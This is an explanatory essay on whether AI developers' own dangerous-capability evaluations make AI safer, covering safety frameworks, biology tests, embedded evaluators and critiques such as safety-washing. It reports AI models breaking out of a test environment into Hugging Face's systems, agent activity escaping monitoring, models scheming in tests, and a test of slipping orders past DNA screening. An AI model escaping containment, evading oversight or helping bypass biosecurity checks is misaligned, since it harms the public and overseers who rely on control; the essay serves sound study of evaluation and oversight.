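# Do AI companies' own dangerous-capability evaluations make AI safer?

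## What an internal dangerous-capability evaluation is, and what it is compared with

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The evaluation is internal when the developer's own staff design, run and interpret it. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run internal evaluations and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company will add safeguards or hold a model back. They also release major models with a system card or similar report, which includes safety test results.

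People disagree about whether this practice makes AI safer. Some think it gives early warning that nobody else can give. Others think it does more harm than good, mainly by making risky releases look responsible. A third group thinks its value depends on whether outsiders can check the work.

*Safety by Measurement*, a review of the field by Grey and Segerie (2025), distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers push it to its limits, propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do by default, and control evaluations measure whether safety measures hold up when a model works against them. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know a great deal about them, and anyone who gets around the refusals gets that knowledge. Grey and Segerie also note that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that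 it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool might have brought it out.

### One biology test, from threat to release

Evaluators start by guessing who might do harm and what stops them today. In biology, they usually picture someone with a little scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen but gets stuck on the laboratory work, where published papers are of limited use. The "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (2025) is a model that "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred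 world-leading specialists.

Company staff use stand-in tasks to test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, because they cannot have a novice try to make one. In one such task, virology troubleshooting, the model reads about an experiment that went wrong and has to say what to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a test of this type, along with tests on laboratory protocols and on predicting how proteins function. Other stand-ins are less like practical laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory internal test in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for it from seven academics, so the model could not have already read the answers.

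Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They may let it reason at length, give it tools, take the best of several attempts or train it further on similar tasks. They also need a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because otherwise they can't tell refusal from inability. Too little elicitation, or under-elicitation, makes the model seem less capable than it is. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

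A test score means little without a human comparison. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported results for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so the figure reflects the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

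A score alone does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Beating virologists on written questions falls short of enabling a novice to make a virus, and someone has to judge by how much. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI put ChatGPT agent in the High category as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has since divided the company's biology tests into those that bear on High, those that bear on the more severe "Critical" level, and those that are only informative. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

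The rating determines which safeguards a model needs and when. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. To guard against misuse in biology, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones), and allows looser settings only for users it has vetted.

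A company decides separately, and often earlier, whether to use a model internally, meaning in its own research and operations. This decision became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the company then required before staff could use that model widely: encrypted copies, monitoring of all its tool use, a period of restricted access, and alignment tests that block internal use until the model passes. A Critical rating in cybersecurity led to these measures, and the biology tests had little to do with them.

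The steps fall to different people, and outsiders see some of them much better than others.

| Step | Who does it inside the company | What an outsider usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the threat | Staff experts, often with outside advisers | The wording of the threshold, a summary of the reasoning |
| Choosing tasks | The evaluation team | Names and short descriptions, seldom the questions |
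| Elicitation | The evaluation team | A brief account of the methods |
| Scoring | The evaluation team | The figures that the company publishes |
| Rating against the threshold | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; Anthropic's subject experts, who draft its risk reports | The conclusion and reasons, after redaction |
| Building safeguards | Engineering and security staff | A general description; invited testers can attack them |
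| Deciding | OpenAI's leadership; Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The release itself; a decision on internal use often only later |

OpenAI's evaluation team is called Preparedness. In its first framework, OpenAI made the team responsible for research, testing and forecasting, and had it report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group makes recommendations, the leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees both.

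SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates what an invited outsider can do within this chain. OpenAI gave it access on October 26, 2026. SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers off and a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards. One task was to get a request past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. With only the classifiers off, though, the model refused 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused 100%. The public would have had the classifiers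 on in any case, so the fix restored a second barrier for cases where someone tricks the classifiers or has permission to work without them. SecureBio chose its own methods, but OpenAI decided the model's rating and whether to release it.

### Who else tests

SecureBio's assessment is an example of commissioned external testing, in which a company invites an outside body to examine a model and sets the access and the dates. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most such work has tested models through a remote interface, without seeing the systems in which the company trains and uses them. The line between external and internal testing is blurred because companies publish outsiders' results in their own system cards. For example, Turner found that the GPT-6.2 card includes an evaluation by a firm called Sequitur Research, which had the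 model alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with the same kind of access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first such assessment took place in March 2026, when a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. So far, embedded evaluators have looked more at how companies monitor and contain their models than at whether the models could help make a weapon. The evaluators' independence depends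 on terms that the companies have only begun to write.

Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and the GPT-6 Astra card has sections on both. When the model's cyber abilities approached the Critical level, OpenAI announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test those abilities too. A government tester has no product to sell, but in arrangements like this one it depends on the access the company grants.

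### Origins

The practice dates largely from 2023. Before releasing GPT-4 that March, OpenAI had more than fifty outside experts probe the model, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. The centre found the versions it tested ineffective at this, but it could not train the model further and did not have the final version. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed that developers routinely test models for dangerous capabilities and the propensity to use them, and base training and release decisions on the results. The centre's testing team later became METR. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies, the template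 for today's safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### What the frameworks now promise

In early versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

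Anthropic uses its internal tests in the risk reports it has promised to publish every three to six months. The company's own experts draft the reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve.

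Anthropic's commitment to outside testing is limited. It promises to have capability evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". It must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the company has redacted so much of it that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Crossing a biology threshold does not trigger the requirement. However, the Trust can ask for a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company says it is working toward comprehensive public review of all its reports.

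OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording gives them even more discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible" and Google DeepMind's statement that it draws on external evaluations "as appropriate". Google DeepMind built its framework around what it calls critical capability levels, with early-warning tests meant to trigger before a model reaches one. OpenAI's text dates from 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a replacement was in preparation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The checkpoint would then come during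 development instead of at release.

### Better than what?

Calling internal evaluations a net benefit implies a comparison, and people on different sides of the argument often compare them with different things.

The easiest comparison is with no testing, where the company builds and releases the same models on the same dates but nobody checks them for dangerous abilities beforehand. Almost any competent test is better than none, unless it misleads people or causes damage of its own.

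A tougher comparison is with testing done only by external evaluators or governments. The company's own testers then get credit only for what those outsiders would have missed. That could be a lot, since employees can examine a model during training and know how to get the most out of it, but it could be very little if outsiders had the same access.

Another comparison is with the work that the scarce specialists on evaluation teams might otherwise do, such as strengthening safeguards, protecting models from theft or working on alignment. A testing programme can have some value and still be a poor use of their time.

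The most demanding alternative is to halt further development until safety is shown. Someone who compares evaluations with that alternative will see a test that clears a model for release as helping a dangerous activity continue. Tests would still have a role under a halt, but the developer would have to demonstrate safety, and failing to find danger would not be enough. No capability test could demonstrate safety alone, given the asymmetry that Grey and Segerie describe.

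### The sum of benefits and harms

Whichever comparison one picks, the same quantities matter:

net benefit = (chance that the test finds a danger × chance that the finding changes a decision × harm avoided) − (harm from false reassurance + harm caused by the tests + harm from delayed rules)

The benefit of an evaluation depends on both the chance that it detects a danger and the chance that the company responds by changing a release date or a safeguard. If either chance is low, the benefit is small, however high the other is. The two chances are also linked, because a company that knows a bad result will delay a release by months has a motive not to look very hard.

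Each quantity is a difference from the chosen alternative, so the choice of alternative can reverse the answer. In an invented example, a model has a hidden ability, internal testers have a 60% chance of finding it, a finding leads to better safeguards half the time, and those safeguards prevent 80 units of harm. The expected benefit over no testing is 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 = 24 units. If outsiders working alone would have had a 40% chance, internal testing adds only 20 percentage points, and its benefit over outside testing is 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8 units. If testing in-house also causes 10 units of harm that both alternatives would avoid, it is 14 units better than no testing but 2 units worse than outside testing. Nobody has real figures for this calculation, and for rare catastrophes the harm avoided is so large and uncertain that it can dominate the result.

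False reassurance does harm when a test misses a danger and someone who trusts the result drops a precaution they would otherwise have taken. If nobody drops a precaution, missing the danger is no worse than not testing. The tests themselves can also cause harm, including leaks of dangerous material and accidents with models that testers have stripped of safeguards or pushed to attack things. Charnock and colleagues note that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were undergoing internal testing at the time, so this harm is not just hypothetical.

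The harm from delayed rules is the hardest to estimate. If legislators put off binding requirements because companies do their own testing, everyone those requirements would have protected loses that protection, including people harmed by models from companies that hardly test. One developer's careful evaluation could therefore contribute to harm from another developer's model, and this effect would not appear in any system card.

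## The case that internal evaluations make AI safer

Defenders of internal evaluations make five main arguments, which concern the access that employees have, the danger of models that are not yet public, the risk of spreading test material, what company leaders need to know, and the groundwork for future laws. Most of these arguments show that somebody has to test inside the company, but fewer show that it has to be an employee, since an outside evaluator embedded in the company could also do it.

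### Access

A tester who has only the public version of a model can't see when in training an ability appeared, or read the reasoning behind the model's answers. Employees can use the helpful-only model, the checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the full reasoning records, which may show, for example, that the model suspected a test. If the signs of danger lie mainly in that material, employees will find things that outsiders miss. Even the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who urged researchers to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), granted that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

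However, companies can give outsiders the same material, and they increasingly do. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models, along with raw records of the models' reasoning. SecureBio and METR have both tested models without the usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outsiders have tested early checkpoints of the company's models since GPT-4.

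Defenders can answer that outsiders mostly see a model in isolation and often late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some faults also lie in the company's systems rather than the model. Charnock and colleagues describe one at Anthropic, where changing a single software setting led the monitoring system to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, so that much of it could escape monitoring. Someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice. But METR's embedded evaluator found the fault, so the example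 supports testing from inside without showing that the tester must be a company employee.

### Danger before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argues that testing a model just before release is too late to prevent some of the harm it can do. Crash-testing a car before selling it is early enough, because the main danger is to the people who will use it. METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology, for which society demands precautions long before anyone uses it. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and run it themselves, and employees can misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. METR therefore asks companies to test for dangerous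 capabilities before wide internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

Events in 2026 supported the premise. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and in August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. In Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for risks in new models, said that "the most important thing to do is test this early".

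Still, testing a model does not prevent its theft. METR points out that a company can end misuse by switching a model off, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Much of what METR recommends is therefore about security, monitoring and openness. Learning of a danger early also helps little if the company does not act on it. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had co-written a paper with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

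The best reply is that safeguards cost money and a company needs to know where to spend it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. It reserves its strictest security for Astra and for cyber-related work. Without early tests, it would have to apply that security to every model or guess which ones need it. Early testing is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, and METR takes much the same view of tests before release. The argument holds even if the testers aren't employees. METR wants independent experts to scrutinise the companies' precautions, because the public bears the risk of secret models without having agreed to it.

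### Keeping dangerous material in few hands

A good biology test may contain the solution to a laboratory problem that would stop a novice, and a good cyber test may contain a working attack. Each extra person who holds such material makes a leak more likely. Publishing it can also put the answers into later models' training data, which spoils the test. Sharing access to helpful-only models carries a similar risk. As Charnock and colleagues explain, remote testing often means sending login credentials over the internet, and attackers commonly use stolen credentials to break into organisations. Someone who stole a tester's credentials might be able to remove a model's safety controls or copy its weights.

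Another problem with outside testing is that models can go beyond a test's intended limits. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two outside partners had found such incidents. But models have also escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, so these incidents are weak evidence that testing by employees is safer.

The secrecy argument is about how many people have access and how well the company controls them. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators use company-managed devices and secure rooms, and wait for a period before joining a competitor. They argue that under strict enough terms, an evaluator could be less likely than an employee to carry trade secrets to a rival, since employees may be free to move at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports a move between rivals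 in early 2026, when Scandinaro left safety work at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of Preparedness.

The danger of the test questions doesn't justify hiding the results either. METR compares a dangerous capability to a newly found software flaw, which a responsible person discloses, though not immediately. It gives the example of image generators. People who know that a version without safeguards can produce a convincing photograph of any scene can distrust such images and are harder to fool.

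### What the people in charge believe

If a company trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, its leaders will probably have either wrongly believed it was safe or known the risk and gone ahead because they expected a competitor to do so anyway. A sound test corrects the false belief. It can also ease the pressure to go ahead if competitors have agreed to stop at the same result. This supports internal evaluations in particular only if leaders listen more readily to colleagues than to outsiders. That is plausible, since colleagues know how the company works, can explain a result in person and have no obvious wish to embarrass the company.

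Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some reason to doubt that internal evaluations make AI safer. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides of a dispute over the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The three feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Employees who report bad news depend on the company for their living, so fear of dismissal could silence them even if OpenAI had good grounds.

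TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. One worry is that no single team now oversees all the risks. But the new arrangement may also have an advantage, as TNW notes, because a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". Testers who work alongside the engineers may find it easier to get problems fixed.

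Bengio objects that the heads of the leading companies have spoken about catastrophic risk for years and, in his view, have done too little about it. If he is right, they lack the will to act more than they lack information. But someone can fear AI in general without knowing whether a particular model can break into a particular kind of network. OpenAI slowed its work in August partly because of a specific finding about Astra. Outsiders also struggle to get leaders to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

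### Groundwork for rules

Before a legislature can usefully require a test, someone has to write the tasks, learn what the scores mean and train people to run it. That takes practice on the most capable models, which the companies have. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), which drew on a year of work across four model releases, reported that models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in some areas of biology, but still fell short of the company's thresholds for substantially higher national security risk. Repeated tests like these show how fast an ability is growing, which a single test cannot do.

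But much of the groundwork came from outside the companies, including METR's proposal for the policies behind today's safety frameworks. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a guide for people choosing a job, notes that government institutes, Apollo Research and METR all run dangerous-capability evaluations and shape public discussion of AI risk. Companies may also not share the methods they develop. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against working at the leading companies, warns that contracts may forbid employees to take important insights elsewhere.

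Companies have shared some of their work. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes how the company released material from its red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), including a dataset downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Staff also take their skills with them when they leave. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he was moving to METR. Such moves matter because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments, and those that are may have to take staff off other work. Illinois and the European Union are now writing outside evaluators into their rules, and the companies are an obvious place to find trained people. This is an argument for internal testing as a stage in building a wider supply of evaluators, and it will weaken as outsiders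 gain experience, except where new AI abilities require new kinds of test.

### Employees or embedded outsiders

There are currently too few embedded evaluators to take over companies' own evaluations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement from October under which six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a similar plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Charnock and colleagues report that the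 visiting evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

Companies could remove most of these limits by granting more access and paying for more evaluators, but there would still be other reasons to use employees. The engineers who built a model have a feel for how to improve its performance, which they may never have written down and which helps with elicitation. Some decisions also have to be made quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This example involves monitoring rather than capability testing, but a company that relied entirely on outsiders to understand its models would struggle to respond that quickly.

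Proposals for embedded evaluators assume that companies also do their own testing. Charnock and colleagues, for example, want outsiders to have the same access as employees who do similar assessments. They also note that nuclear power, banking and meat production all have on-site inspections, and in those industries the inspectors do not replace the operator's own checks. A company therefore has good reason to employ its own testers, but this does not mean that they alone should interpret the results.

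### Whether to take the job

Specialists whom companies want to hire for this work have to decide for themselves whether it makes AI safer. When Scandinaro took over Preparedness, he wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time for the work. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a piece of career advice, recommends some safety, governance and security roles on the grounds that a person in them can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

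This reasoning assumes that people can separate the job from the company's main business, which is hard in evaluation work. In a CV submitted to Congress, Graham (2025) described himself as responsible for "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". The same skills serve both purposes, because a technique that brings out a model's full ability in a test may also improve the product.

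*Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a different objection, that one more researcher, even one who resists the company's incentives, is unlikely to improve the odds much. That could be true of a large safety department but not of a small team that lacks, say, a virologist. The researcher's effect also depends on who would otherwise get the job. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and carrying on, which may mean taking part in enormous harm. Bengio answers that organisations outside the companies, including LawZero, the non-profit he founded, need those people too.

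Working at a company may also change how a person judges evidence, which is a serious problem if their job is to decide whether a result is alarming. One contributor to *Anonymous advice*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that people at the companies tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed this partly to motivated reasoning and conformity. Benton's account complicates this, because he says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they continue to build. The anonymous contributor advised spending some time at the companies and some time outside them, as Benton is now doing.

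## The case that they do more harm than good

Some of the harshest critics of AI evaluations fear AI as much as the evaluators do. One is Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules to prevent human extinction by superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). In 2026 Alfour argued that evaluation work is harmful, that nobody should put more money or attention into it, and that it might be best to stop it. His reasons were that evaluations achieve little unless the law forbids dangerous models, that they move the burden of proof from AI companies to the public, and that evaluators depend on the companies whose models they test.

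He was attacking external evaluators, mainly Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. A company's own testers are closer to the people who decide on releases but less free to speak in public, so some of his arguments are weaker against internal evaluations and others are stronger.

### Tests without a law behind them

An outside evaluator who finds a danger can't stop a release. Alfour points out that Apollo Research's explanation of how its work would make AI safer had as its first two assumptions that regulations would require independent audits and that they would require action on worrying results. He saw no such regulations and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. He concludes that the tests are not worth much until the law bans dangerous capabilities, and that evaluators would do better to campaign for that ban.

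This argument is weaker against internal evaluations, because a company needs no law to act on its own results. OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 partly because of evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. But a company can drop a promise that only it enforces. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It gave up the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. For internal evaluations, then, Alfour's premise should be that without a law, they matter only as long as the company wants them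 to.

People who replied to Alfour online pointed out that laws do exist, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said evaluators had helped bring them about. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's policy, describes companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. Another reply argued that without existing tests, legislators would have to give an agency broad powers to work out the details, which takes more political will. Demand for evaluators is also growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

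These replies show that some regulation exists, but Alfour's main premise is narrower. He wants the law to stop companies from building or releasing dangerous models, whereas SB 53, for example, requires them to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. The legal record gives some evidence on whether company testing hastened such laws or helped keep them mild.

### Testers who depend on the company

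Alfour objects that outside evaluators depend on AI companies, which decide when and on what terms they get access, and that evaluators and company staff share friends, funders and career paths. Internal testers depend on the company even more, since it pays them and can dismiss them. However, part of the harm Alfour describes comes from evaluators calling themselves independent, because the public may then take their silence about extinction as a sign that all is well. Internal evaluations are less likely to mislead people in this way, since few expect employees to be independent of their employer. They are most likely to do so when a company publishes outsiders' results alongside its own.

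Alfour's critics replied that some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, that financial regulators also hire from banks, and that he should point to bad decisions instead of friendships. He answered that companies hide a lot, so personal ties are some of the best evidence outsiders have. Such ties are a fair reason for suspicion, but they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

The ties are also a political weakness. Anton Leicht noted in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the same funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that want to make evaluations compulsory, and he predicted that opponents would exploit this. Something similar was happening by September 2026, when Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators had come under attack for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work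 out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. An internal team is a less obvious target, though companies have hired from the same circles.

### Getting used to alarming results

Leicht calls evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy, but he worries that people will get used to ignoring alarming results. This would happen after a few cases in which evaluators report that a model can do something frightening, the company releases it anyway, and no disaster follows. Writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, he imagined a later debate in which opponents of regulation recall that evaluators had worried about o1, that OpenAI had released it anyway, and that it had done no harm. They would then ask why anyone should listen to the evaluators this time.

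Leicht argues that evaluators lose credibility when they sound the alarm and then say nothing as the release goes ahead, whether or not current models are seriously dangerous. In his view, if the results show that they are, it is a scandal that companies keep releasing them, and evaluators should be demanding a halt. If the results show only where the technology is heading, as he believed, the releases are acceptable, but the dramatic reporting is overblown and gives people a reason to discount the next warning.

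The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a model is dangerous without safeguards but acceptable with them, which is the premise of the companies' frameworks. On that view, when OpenAI rates a model High in biology, adds safeguards and releases it, the safeguards are the response to the alarming result. This answer depends on how well the safeguards work, which is harder for outsiders to judge than a test score. A newspaper reader who sees "High" followed by a normal launch may still draw the conclusion that Leicht fears.

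Leicht's argument is in one respect stronger against internal evaluations than against outside ones. When an outside evaluator raises an alarm and the company goes ahead, people can see a disagreement. When the company itself issues the warning alongside the launch, the warning looks like a formality. Leicht also points out that alarming results can be good advertising, because a model that could help a hacker must be good at programming. The company chooses which results to feature in its system card, and it gains most from results that are frightening enough to impress customers but not enough to delay the release.

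Results may also fail to prompt action because people interpret them according to what they already believe. Leicht compares them to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. If a model schemes against its users in a test, people who were already worried see a dangerous ability, while others reply that the testers told it to scheme. Safety frameworks are supposed to prevent this argument by defining in advance what counts as dangerous, but they do so only partly, since Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify which tests would settle the matter.

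Leicht's claim that people get used to ignoring results was more a forecast than a finding, and events in 2026 point both ways. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so the companies could still react after years of alarming system cards. But they slowed down after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. That fits Leicht's fear that test results alone no longer lead people to act, although OpenAI's early findings about Astra also played a part.

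Leicht proposes that each evaluation lead to a plain recommendation, from no release to unrestricted release, with a statement of whether the result concerns the current model or future ones. A neutral body, rather than the evaluators, could make the recommendation. People could then check, when a model turned out to be harmless, whether anyone had called it dangerous. If OpenAI published its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations alongside its leaders' decisions, readers could see when the leaders had overruled the group.

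### Safety-washing

Leicht's argument assumes that people learn to ignore the warnings, whereas the safety-washing argument is that the testing reassures them. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay from early 2023, defines the term, by analogy with greenwashing, as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when that isn't true. A company might focus on whichever approach to safety suits it, use the word "safety" for other virtues such as lack of bias, or show off a safety team that has little power.

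The essay lists several harms. People lose track of which safety work matters. Some join or invest in the company without realising that they are contributing to harm. Others relax and take fewer precautions. The company also has less reason to become safer, because it already gets credit for being safe. This last harm could occur even if every test were accurate. If customers, recruits and legislators reward a company for running tests, and can't tell whether it acted on the results, it can be rewarded without paying for safeguards.

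Large numbers of tests can be misleading too. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks that the EU AI Act is meant to cover. Not one question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. A company could therefore report extensive testing for bias and false statements without testing for these dangers, creating what *Bench-2-CoP* calls "a false sense of security". But the count covers benchmark questions, so it is weak evidence about companies' own dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI, for example, has a separate rating for AI self-improvement.

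In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting the terms of safety engineering but stripping them of their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Aviation authorities, for instance, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in general, which doesn't show how it will fail when someone uses it to pick military targets or run a power station. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials who hear familiar terms will approve systems that have only a "veneer of safety".

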